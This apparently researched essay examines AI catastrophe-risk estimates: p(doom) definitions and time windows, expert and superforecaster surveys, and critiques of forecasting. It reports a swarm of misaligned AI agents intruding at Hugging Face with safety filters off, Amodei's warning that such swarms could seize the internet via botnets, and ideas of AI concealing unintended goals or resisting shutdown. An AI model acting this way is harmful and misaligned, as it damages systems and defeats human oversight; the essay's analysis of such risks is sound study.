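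Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others answered the question by calculation. The reaction could spread only if fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it. Most of the loss came from radiation given off by hot electrons. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes without heating the next layer.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up a version of the calculation in 1946. Where they didn't know a quantity, they chose a dangerous value for it. For instance, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed a reaction at every collision. The energy losses still exceeded the gains at any temperature. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but reaching those would have taken bombs far larger than any then under consideration. They still asked for more work, because their argument was complex and its experimental basis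 was poor.

According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists already knew that igniting the atmosphere was impossible when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it before the first atomic test, in July 1945. They may have had less reason to be sure than this suggests. Three months after the test, Teller told Fermi that it had carried a greater risk than a later hydrogen bomb would, because their conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. The fact that the atmosphere did not ignite is weaker evidence that the risk was low than it might seem, because nobody would have survived to record the other result.

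Homeland Security News Wire presents the episode as a model for the AI debate, and in some respects it is one. Before the test, the physicists investigated a terrible possibility without assuming it was likely. Where they lacked knowledge, they erred toward overestimating the danger, which made their reassuring answer more convincing.

The comparison fails because the physicists understood the relevant forces well and could assess the danger with a single comparison of energy gained against energy lost, whereas nobody has a theory that predicts whether a superintelligent system would resist correction. The answer may depend on training methods that don't exist yet and on choices that companies have not made. Neither side can currently produce a calculation as good as Bethe's to show that advanced AI will be safe or that it will be dangerous.

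### Amodei's claim about the internet

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that Amodei proposed three steps and committed Anthropic to the first. Amodei gave the Hugging Face intrusion as one of his reasons. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The full passage in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* shows that he meant a swarm more capable than the one in July but similarly misaligned.

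The claim is an extrapolation from a real incident, and Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that criminals and state-backed hackers are also using swarms of agents to automate attacks. Researchers at the company Calif used AI to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to the victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect.

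Most of the criticism concerns the claim that an attack could go beyond serious damage and affect the entire internet. The internet has no single point of control for an attacker to use. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, explains in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that it consists of many networks, whose routers come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems.

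Computing power is another obstacle. An ordinary botnet costs little to operate because it runs on other people's devices, but a swarm also needs AI models and the computers to run them. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that this puts a "leash" on attackers. A company can cut off access to its own model, and attackers who use a freely available one still have to pay for computing. Agents might steal computing power, but John Thickstun of Cornell University thinks they would need human help to get much more of it.

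Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI sceptic, thinks people should heavily discount Amodei's worry but not dismiss it completely. According to udn's *AI可能殺光所有人類、美中競賽不能停？*, a Taiwanese article relaying Guardian reporting, he called it absurd to think the whole internet is vulnerable. He and two colleagues expect attacks on weakly defended sites but consider a collapse of the internet extremely unlikely. The article also cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, could autonomously breach only small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems.

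The institute's finding is stronger evidence than the opinions on either side because it comes from testing. But it describes one model at one time, while Amodei was talking about what later systems could do. Sabin also notes that the July agents' safety filters were switched off, which doesn't weaken the incident as evidence about a swarm without such filters.

A weaker version of the claim has much broader support. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack doesn't have to reach the whole internet to be a disaster. Even Marcus accepts that rogue agents could in theory cut off a region's internet access by hacking a power station.

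In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US Federal Aviation Administration. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, repeated a technology contact's suspicion that superintelligence had caused them. Mullin also said he was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. A router installation caused the aviation agency's outage, JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Microsoft reported a network capacity problem. Officials and the companies have reported no evidence of malicious AI.

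The lack of a takeover by November is almost no evidence against Amodei's forecast. His window of six to twelve months runs from March to September 2027, so both people who believed him and people who thought him absurd would have expected the internet to still be working in November. Even if it is still working in September 2027, that would be only weak evidence against him, because he said that a swarm could be capable of a takeover, not that one would attempt it. Repeating the UK institute's tests on each new model would be more informative, because the tests measure that capability.

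## What a stated probability of catastrophe means

A figure such as "10%" means little until a reader knows four things: the event, the time window, whose estimate it is, and what the speaker assumes will happen first, such as a government ban or the arrival of superintelligence. When speakers leave one of these out, readers can misjudge whether they agree.

Hubinger's post, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, gives the event (AI killing all humans), the time window ("within the next decade") and whose estimate it is ("I personally think"), but it states no condition. Readers can't tell whether he was assuming that companies carry on as they are or had already allowed for the chance that governments step in.

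### The event

The informal name for a figure like Hubinger's is p(doom), short for "probability of doom". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who use the term mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

A reader's comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay that asks people to drop the term, shows how two people can misunderstand each other when they define doom differently. Alice and Bob both think that AI will very probably take power away from humanity, and neither worries much that it will kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of power as doom and puts her p(doom) at 90%. Bob counts only extinction, so he says 5% and adds that AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob expects humanity to stay in charge, but he thinks it 95% likely that humanity won't, and he accepts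 that in exchange for the technology. They never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether the loss of power is acceptable.

A forecast can also mention two events but give a probability for only one. Coxon told a New York City Council hearing in October 2026 that he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control", and that this "could end in human extinction", as quoted in The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. His "more likely than not" applies only to the loss of control.

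A stated probability of catastrophe also depends on which causes the forecaster counts. Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast disasters. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5%. Someone who includes nuclear war and pandemics will give a higher figure without being any more worried about AI.

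### The time window

Converting a probability from one time window to another requires an assumption about how the risk changes from year to year. The simplest is that the risk is the same every year.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is the same, r, in every year. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − r, and the chance of getting through ten is (1 − r)¹⁰. If the risk over ten years is 10%, the chance of getting through them is 90%, so

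(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9, which gives r ≈ 1.05%.

At that yearly rate, the risk over four years is about 4%. If the 10% refers to four years instead, the yearly rate is about 2.6% and the risk over ten years is about 23%.

People do sometimes quote a probability with a different time period from the one it was given for. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) applied the ten-year figure to a period of about four years, which at a constant rate makes the yearly risk two and a half times as high.

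But people who fear superintelligence expect the rate to change over time. Hubinger, for instance, worries about future systems that improve themselves and thinks present models pose little risk. On that view, the risk stays small until such systems exist and then jumps.

Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year for five years and 2% a year for the next five. The total over ten years is about 10%, but the risk over the first four is only 0.4%, about a tenth of what a constant rate with the same total would give. Someone who holds this view and reads that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2030 would think the claim greatly exaggerated.

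The assumption of a constant rate also fails over long periods. At a constant rate, a 10% risk per decade compounds to about 65% over a century. Someone who thinks the danger is concentrated in the years when superintelligence first appears might put the risk for the century at 12%, because she expects that people who survive those years will have learned to control it.

A forecaster can avoid this guesswork by giving figures for more than one time period. The systems that Harford describes put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. A journalist could accurately quote either figure, but the two would give readers very different impressions of the same forecast.

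### The condition

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that it would kill everyone if they did. Her probability that superintelligence causes extinction this century is 10% (0.2 × 0.5). If asked for her p(doom), she might answer 10% or 50%, because people use the term both for the overall probability and for the probability once superintelligence exists. *Stop talking about p(doom)* points out that different versions of the question have different cruxes, the questions whose answers would change someone's mind. In this example, the dispute over the 20% is about how far AI can advance, and the dispute over the 50% is about whether people could control it.

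What people choose to do is also a condition. Suppose the AI industry will follow either a careful path, on which the risk of catastrophe is 1%, or a racing path, on which it is 30%, and suppose each path is equally likely. These numbers are invented too. The overall probability is

½ × 1% + ½ × 30% = 15.5%.

The 15.5% figure is an average of two paths whose risks differ by 29 percentage points. A government deciding whether to enforce care needs to know that difference, and it can't work it out from the average alone. Someone who believes the risk is 15.5% on both paths would state the same overall figure while thinking that care makes no difference.

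The average also changes with a person's view of politics. It falls to 3.9% if the careful path is 90% likely and rises to 27.1% if that path is only 10% likely. Two people who agree completely about the technology could therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of seven.

Amodei made a similar point on CNN in September 2026, when Anderson Cooper asked him for the percentage chance that AI could kill all humans. He gave no new figure, though he had earlier put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, according to Axios. He replied that saying "10%" makes it sound like "a roll of the dice", as quoted in The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, and he preferred to ask which paths go well and which go badly. He thought the chance of something going wrong was "very low" on the right paths and could be higher than 10% on the wrong ones. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* quotes him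 as saying that going too slowly would also raise the risk, because the wrong people would then be in charge of the technology.

Amodei is right that a die is a poor comparison, since nobody chooses how it lands. But his answer is hard to check because he didn't say how likely the industry was to take the right paths. "The right paths" could also just mean whichever ones turn out well, which would make the risk low by definition. He could have described a path in advance, such as one on which every leading company admits outside evaluators by 2028, and given a figure for it. He also runs one of the companies whose choices determine the path.

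The overall figure is still useful to people who can't influence which path the industry takes. The Irish Times asked, half in jest, whether its readers should bother with a pension. A saver has to plan for all the paths the industry might take, so the right figure for her in the example above is 15.5%.

An average can mislead when a person is unsure how dangerous AI is. Suppose she considers 100 possible worlds, with a risk of 0.1% in 90 of them and 50% in the other ten. Her average is about 5%, roughly fifty times the risk in most of the worlds. For this reason, Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when the possible values differ by factors of ten or more, and prefers to show the whole spread. Anyone calculating an expected loss still needs the average, because the ten dangerous worlds account for nearly all of the loss.

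Some forecasters instead split the route to catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose extinction requires that someone builds superintelligence, that it pursues goals nobody intended, and that people fail to stop it. A person who gives each step 50% gets 12.5%. That is correct only if each 50% assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A superintelligence with unintended goals might conceal them, which would make it harder to stop. If she therefore raises the last step to 80%, the answer becomes 20%. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) cautions against simply multiplying guesses, because the uncertainties may depend on one another.

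### Whose credence it is

Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Hubinger's statement doesn't mean Anthropic has officially assigned a 10% probability to extinction. A headline that credits the 10% to "Anthropic" presents one employee's judgement as a company's finding. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, at the New York hearing, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not quantify the worst-case risk.

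A job title can also make a stated probability look like an expert estimate. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) complains that most non-technical people will take "10%" for one when it comes from Hubinger, the head of alignment science, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Gold adds that Hubinger finished college only in 2019. The missing record is a good reason for caution, but a longer career would not have supplied it. Hinton, who has worked on neural networks for decades, has given a figure of 10–20%, yet Axios reports that he told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

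The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, not facts, and that people's desires influence them. Both points apply to optimists as well as pessimists, so they give readers no reason to prefer a lower probability of catastrophe.

One person can also have two figures. Her own reasoning might lead her to 40%, but she might settle on 10% because many well-informed people disagree with her. She could honestly give either figure, since the 40% reflects how strong she finds the arguments and the 10% is the credence she would act on.

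### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of extinction by AI are too unreliable to guide policy, however carefully the forecaster defines them. They first made the argument in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, and reissued the piece in October 2026 because they thought p(doom) was driving public debate more than ever. In the new preface, they make clear that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. They also favour numerical forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a forecasting project.

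Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when a government restricts people, for example by stopping companies from releasing their models openly, it should be able to give them reasons they can examine. A probability alone is not such a reason. If someone announced an 80% probability that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without evidence. They say that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to past cases, a reliable model or a record of good forecasts, and that none of these is available for extinction by AI.

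Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction. That figure doesn't help either, because it would describe only present technology.

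Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is a difference of degree. No event has a single correct reference class, and forecasters have to choose one even for car accidents. Past cases could therefore be a loose guide to AI risk. But they can't show whether the probability is 10% or 0.01%, so the premise still holds for policy purposes.

A reliable model can sometimes make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. They use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin the world's harvests. The calculation works because the system is purely physical. The nearest equivalents for AI estimate how much computing power a machine would need to match the brain, but not whether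 people could control it.

A reader of the essay added that AI has no clear baseline to model. The baseline for asteroids is the risk if nobody tries to deflect them, and for climate change it is the risk if nobody cuts emissions for the climate's sake. But AI companies work on making their systems reliable simply to sell them, so it is hard to say what "no safety effort" would mean. The premise that nobody has a validated model still holds, and the lack of a baseline makes it difficult to give a single figure for the risk without intervention, though a forecaster can still compare two specific policies.

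Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the remaining option, which is to trust forecasters who have been right before. They argue that predicting elections well doesn't show any skill at predicting alien landings or extinction by AI, and that ordinary scoring can't detect people who overestimate rare events.

Narayanan and Kapoor give an example with two forecasters, F and G. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the one-in-a-million event doesn't happen, G's penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001. A correct forecast of 50% for a coin toss gets a penalty of 0.25, so G's mistake has little effect on its overall score. Narayanan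 and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, or a hundred million under another common scoring rule.

These enormous numbers depend on the choice of questions. The example assumes that the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, so only one question in a hundred concerns an event rarer than 1%. A test made up only of very rare events would reveal G's overestimates much sooner. If G gave 1% to each of 500 unrelated events and none happened, that would be strong evidence against G, because if the true rate were 1%, the chance of none happening would be less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call such overestimates "empirically undetectable".

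Their point about transfer is stronger. Even a forecaster with an excellent record on rare accidents might be very bad at judging superintelligence, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. Harford suggests that people might learn something about larger AI disasters from smaller ones, whose losses they can observe. A record of forecasting smaller disasters would be better than no record, but an accident that kills a thousand people is still very different from the end of humanity.

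Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That rule is defensible for legislators, but it isn't evidence that the true risk is low.

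### Whether a forecast of extinction can be wrong

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a more basic objection. She says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have an interest in the matter because they wrote the essay for their company, Mechanize, whose work, critics say, will destroy the world.

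The charge is correct about a single probability. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will not refute Hubinger, since "more than 10%" is compatible with a survival chance of nearly 90%. A flat prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2036 would be easier to refute, though it is far less reasonable. Likewise, neither rain nor sunshine tomorrow can refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. Weather forecasters can still be tested because they make thousands of forecasts, and anyone can check whether it rains on about 70% of the days when they say 70%. Extinction forecasts can't be tested this way because there is no such series of outcomes to check.

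However, people can test the reasons behind the number. Someone whose estimate depends on AI soon taking over most AI research will have to lower it if that doesn't happen, and laboratory experiments could prove someone wrong who thinks that training can't remove unintended goals. Davila Montenegro thinks a credible forecast should include its assumptions and the observations that would change it. Khlaaf's objection is fair against anyone who can't name such an observation. It applies equally to people who call the risk negligible, because another ten years of survival would not prove them right.

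### The case for stating a number anyway

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that people who avoid numbers make them in vaguer words. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", which might mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a billion to another.

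Warnings can be just as vague. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano names the event clearly, but "meaningful" could mean 2% or 40%, and "the very near term" could mean next year or the end of the decade.

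Hickman compares verbal and numerical forecasts made before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021 a Foreign Policy article said that Moscow probably wouldn't invade, and in late January President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". It is hard to tell from these phrases how much the danger had grown. Over the same period the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% to 45%, then reached 70% about two weeks before the invasion. This is good evidence that numbers make changes easier to follow, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because invasions have many precedents and the forecasters learned the outcome within weeks.

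Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, which politicians turn back into vague fears. But they also say 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. That puts their own threshold at around 0.015%, which they could hardly have conveyed without a number.

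Numbers also let other people check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Anyone who gives human extinction a 10% chance and the death of at least a billion people a 5% chance has made a mistake, because extinction would also kill at least a billion people.

One of Hickman's examples contains a subtler mistake. She imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original total, so the three figures can't all be right. Nobody could have found the error if the sceptic had said only that the risk was negligible now and would be more worrying after an attack.

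Consistency doesn't make a forecast accurate. The person who gives aliens an 80% chance of landing could have consistent beliefs about aliens. Checking for consistency can rule out some sets of probabilities, but it can't show whether a consistent forecast of 1% is more accurate than a consistent forecast of 30%, so it doesn't resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody knows whom to trust.

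A stronger reply is that decisions imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $100 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. The restriction is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.2%, since halving a 0.2% risk would save an expected $100 billion. An official who accepts those estimates but rejects the restriction as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%. It is harder to infer a probability from an official's decision if she has other reasons for it, such as believing that the restriction violates people's rights or doubting that it would reduce the risk at all.

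Someone who refuses to discuss numbers can still imply one. At the New York hearing, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said it doesn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe is 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these is "remotely acceptable", according to The Indian Express. So the highest acceptable chance must be below 1%. If a company holds this view and trains a new model, it must either think the model's risk is below that limit or be ignoring its own standard.

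Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations also involve probabilities, since they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Hickman asks by how much, and a reader of the original essay asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can forecast such risks. This objection is sound, because claiming that a policy would raise the risk means comparing two probabilities of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor call unreliable. Their premises are reasons to distrust every confident estimate, including low ones, but don't by themselves show that restrictions are a mistake.

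Their recommendations are easier to defend when the policies make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader also wanted such policies to help if the risk is high. Process rules such as incident reporting could meet both tests, so legislators can support them without agreeing on a probability. By contrast, a halt to AI development would sacrifice far too much if the risk it removed were one in a million, but would be well worth it if that risk were 30%. People who argue about a halt by weighing its benefits against its drawbacks therefore need at least a rough idea of where in that range they think the risk lies.

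## How far experts differ on the probability of catastrophe, and why

Experts differ widely on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero. Several groups have surveyed hundreds or thousands of people to find out what others think.

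### Surveys of AI researchers

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading venues, and 2,778 of them replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) calls it the largest survey of its kind. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that people with strong views on extinction would not be especially likely to reply. Most respondents also received $50.

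Respondents saw one of three versions of the question about extinction, chosen at random. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second named the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third kept the first version's wording but added a limit of 100 years. The median answer was 10% for the second version and 5% for the other two.

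The version about control should not have had the highest median, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the wording probably caused the difference. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to picture. If the time limit had any effect, it should have lowered the answers, but the median did not change.

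Another experiment, which AI Impacts discusses as a possible objection to its own results, found a far larger effect. The experimenters showed people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those to the usual question. AI Impacts notes that, as far as it knows, nobody has repeated the result. It also argues that someone who really means one in a million, but feels obliged to give a whole percentage, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This argument is convincing about the many people who answered 10% or 50%, but less so about those who answered 1% or 5%, who may have picked a low number on a scale of 0 to 100 to express "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

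AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the group sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the general version of the question had risen from 5% to 10%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so even the middle half of the answers differed by a factor of up to 25.

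The median doubled between the two surveys, but the mean answer to the general version rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the doubling doesn't show that researchers had become twice as worried. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, and the median jumps from one to the other when the share answering at least 10% passes one half. Grace and colleagues reported that this share was between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the question, so a change in the answers of a few people in every hundred could have moved the median.

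The question behind these figures combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody can tell how respondents divided their answers between the two. Some respondents commented that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind, so literal extinction may account for only a small part of the figures.

### Who chose to answer

In the 2024 round, about 760 people gave a probability of at least 10%. That is half of those who answered but less than 4% of those invited. If the researchers who didn't reply were much less worried than those who did, the published median would be far too high.

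AI Impacts offers indirect evidence from its 2023 survey against a large bias of this kind. Respondents who said they had previously thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about extinction, yet they gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. Very few people abandoned the survey when they reached the alarming questions. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, so their underrepresentation would push the results up slightly. People with first degrees from Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, which would push the results down.

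Grace is defending her own survey, but her checks are specific and some could have gone against her. They leave one gap, because no analysis of the people who replied can show what those who didn't reply think. A researcher who finds speculation about the future of AI a waste of time, for example, might delete even a neutral invitation.

The 2024 sample also probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. This could shift the median in either direction, since those companies have employed both people who resigned over the danger and people who think it is exaggerated.

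A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about a harm he considers nearly certain, such as deepfakes. Portfolio cites another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their chief concern in a free-text answer. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% said the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

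### Forecasters against specialists

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams. They could win prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy.

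The median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was about 2%. Months of argument, with money at stake, did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

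On a later question about a much smaller disaster, superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median superforecaster gave it 70% and the median expert 62%. The comparison with the earlier forecasts is loose because the panels and dates differ, but it suggests that the two groups disagree mainly about whether harm from AI could grow large enough to end humanity, and much less about whether AI will cause serious harm at all.

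The threshold also explains an alarming recent result. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and gave 18 of them each a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual. But the study counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina did enough damage to meet that threshold, though it didn't threaten human survival. The 18 probabilities also can't simply be added up. If the risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they were all different descriptions of the same few events, it could be little more than 10%.

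### Asking the machines

AI systems now make such forecasts too. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, the project Harford described in the Financial Times, they estimate a less than 5% chance that AI will kill about a billion people by 2050.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question. Kauk asked each model five times at every setting and averaged its answers. The median across models was 10%, and nine in ten models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. Of the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, nine in ten gave between 0% and 70%.

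Kauk's higher figure doesn't conflict with the Outlook's, because Kauk's question has no time limit and includes disempowerment in which nobody dies. The figure also adds almost nothing to what the human surveys show. The models learned from text that includes the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, forecasters or polls. Their answers are therefore not independent evidence, just as an agency report isn't 241 times more likely to be true because 241 newspapers print it. Kauk points out that people who ask a chatbot about the danger may wrongly conclude that humans agree about it.

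One of his results is harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures: about 13% for a typical expensive model, compared with about 7% for a typical cheap one. The expensive models might be better at assessing what AI can do, or their training data might include more writing by people who worry about it. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether their answers change.

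The main results look more consistent when the outcome and the time window appear next to each figure:

| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
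| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 70% |

Differences in the questions asked explain much of the gap between the estimates at the top and bottom of the table, but they can't explain the gap between 3% and 0.38%, or the spread among researchers who answered an identically worded question.

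### Are the sceptics unfamiliar with the arguments?

People who worry about AI sometimes suspect that their critics haven't read the arguments. Field tested this by asking 111 people, mostly academic machine learning researchers, how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements about the risk from AI.

One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will seek certain intermediate goals, such as not being switched off, whatever their final goals are. Only 21% of the respondents said they knew at least a fair amount about it, and 63% had at most heard the term. Another was scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared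 with 41% of the rest.

Field thinks that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. His data support only a weak version of this claim. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which means that the two measures share about 5% of their variation (the square of the correlation).

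Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who already fear AI have a reason to read about AI safety. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme, and they were far more familiar with the ideas and far more worried than the others. A small group like that can by itself produce a modest correlation between familiarity and worry.

Field tested whether reading changes minds by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but the change was small enough that it could have been chance. The test was weak, because only 87 people continued past the reading and five minutes with an excerpt is too little time to learn the arguments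 well. Still, if ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, reading one of them should have had a visible effect.

Consistent with this, researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey who had thought a lot about machines smarter than humans gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who had hardly thought about them. Familiarity may explain why some people hold particular views, such as the belief that an off switch solves everything, but it explains little of the spread from 1% to 25%.

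### Can months of discussion close the gap?

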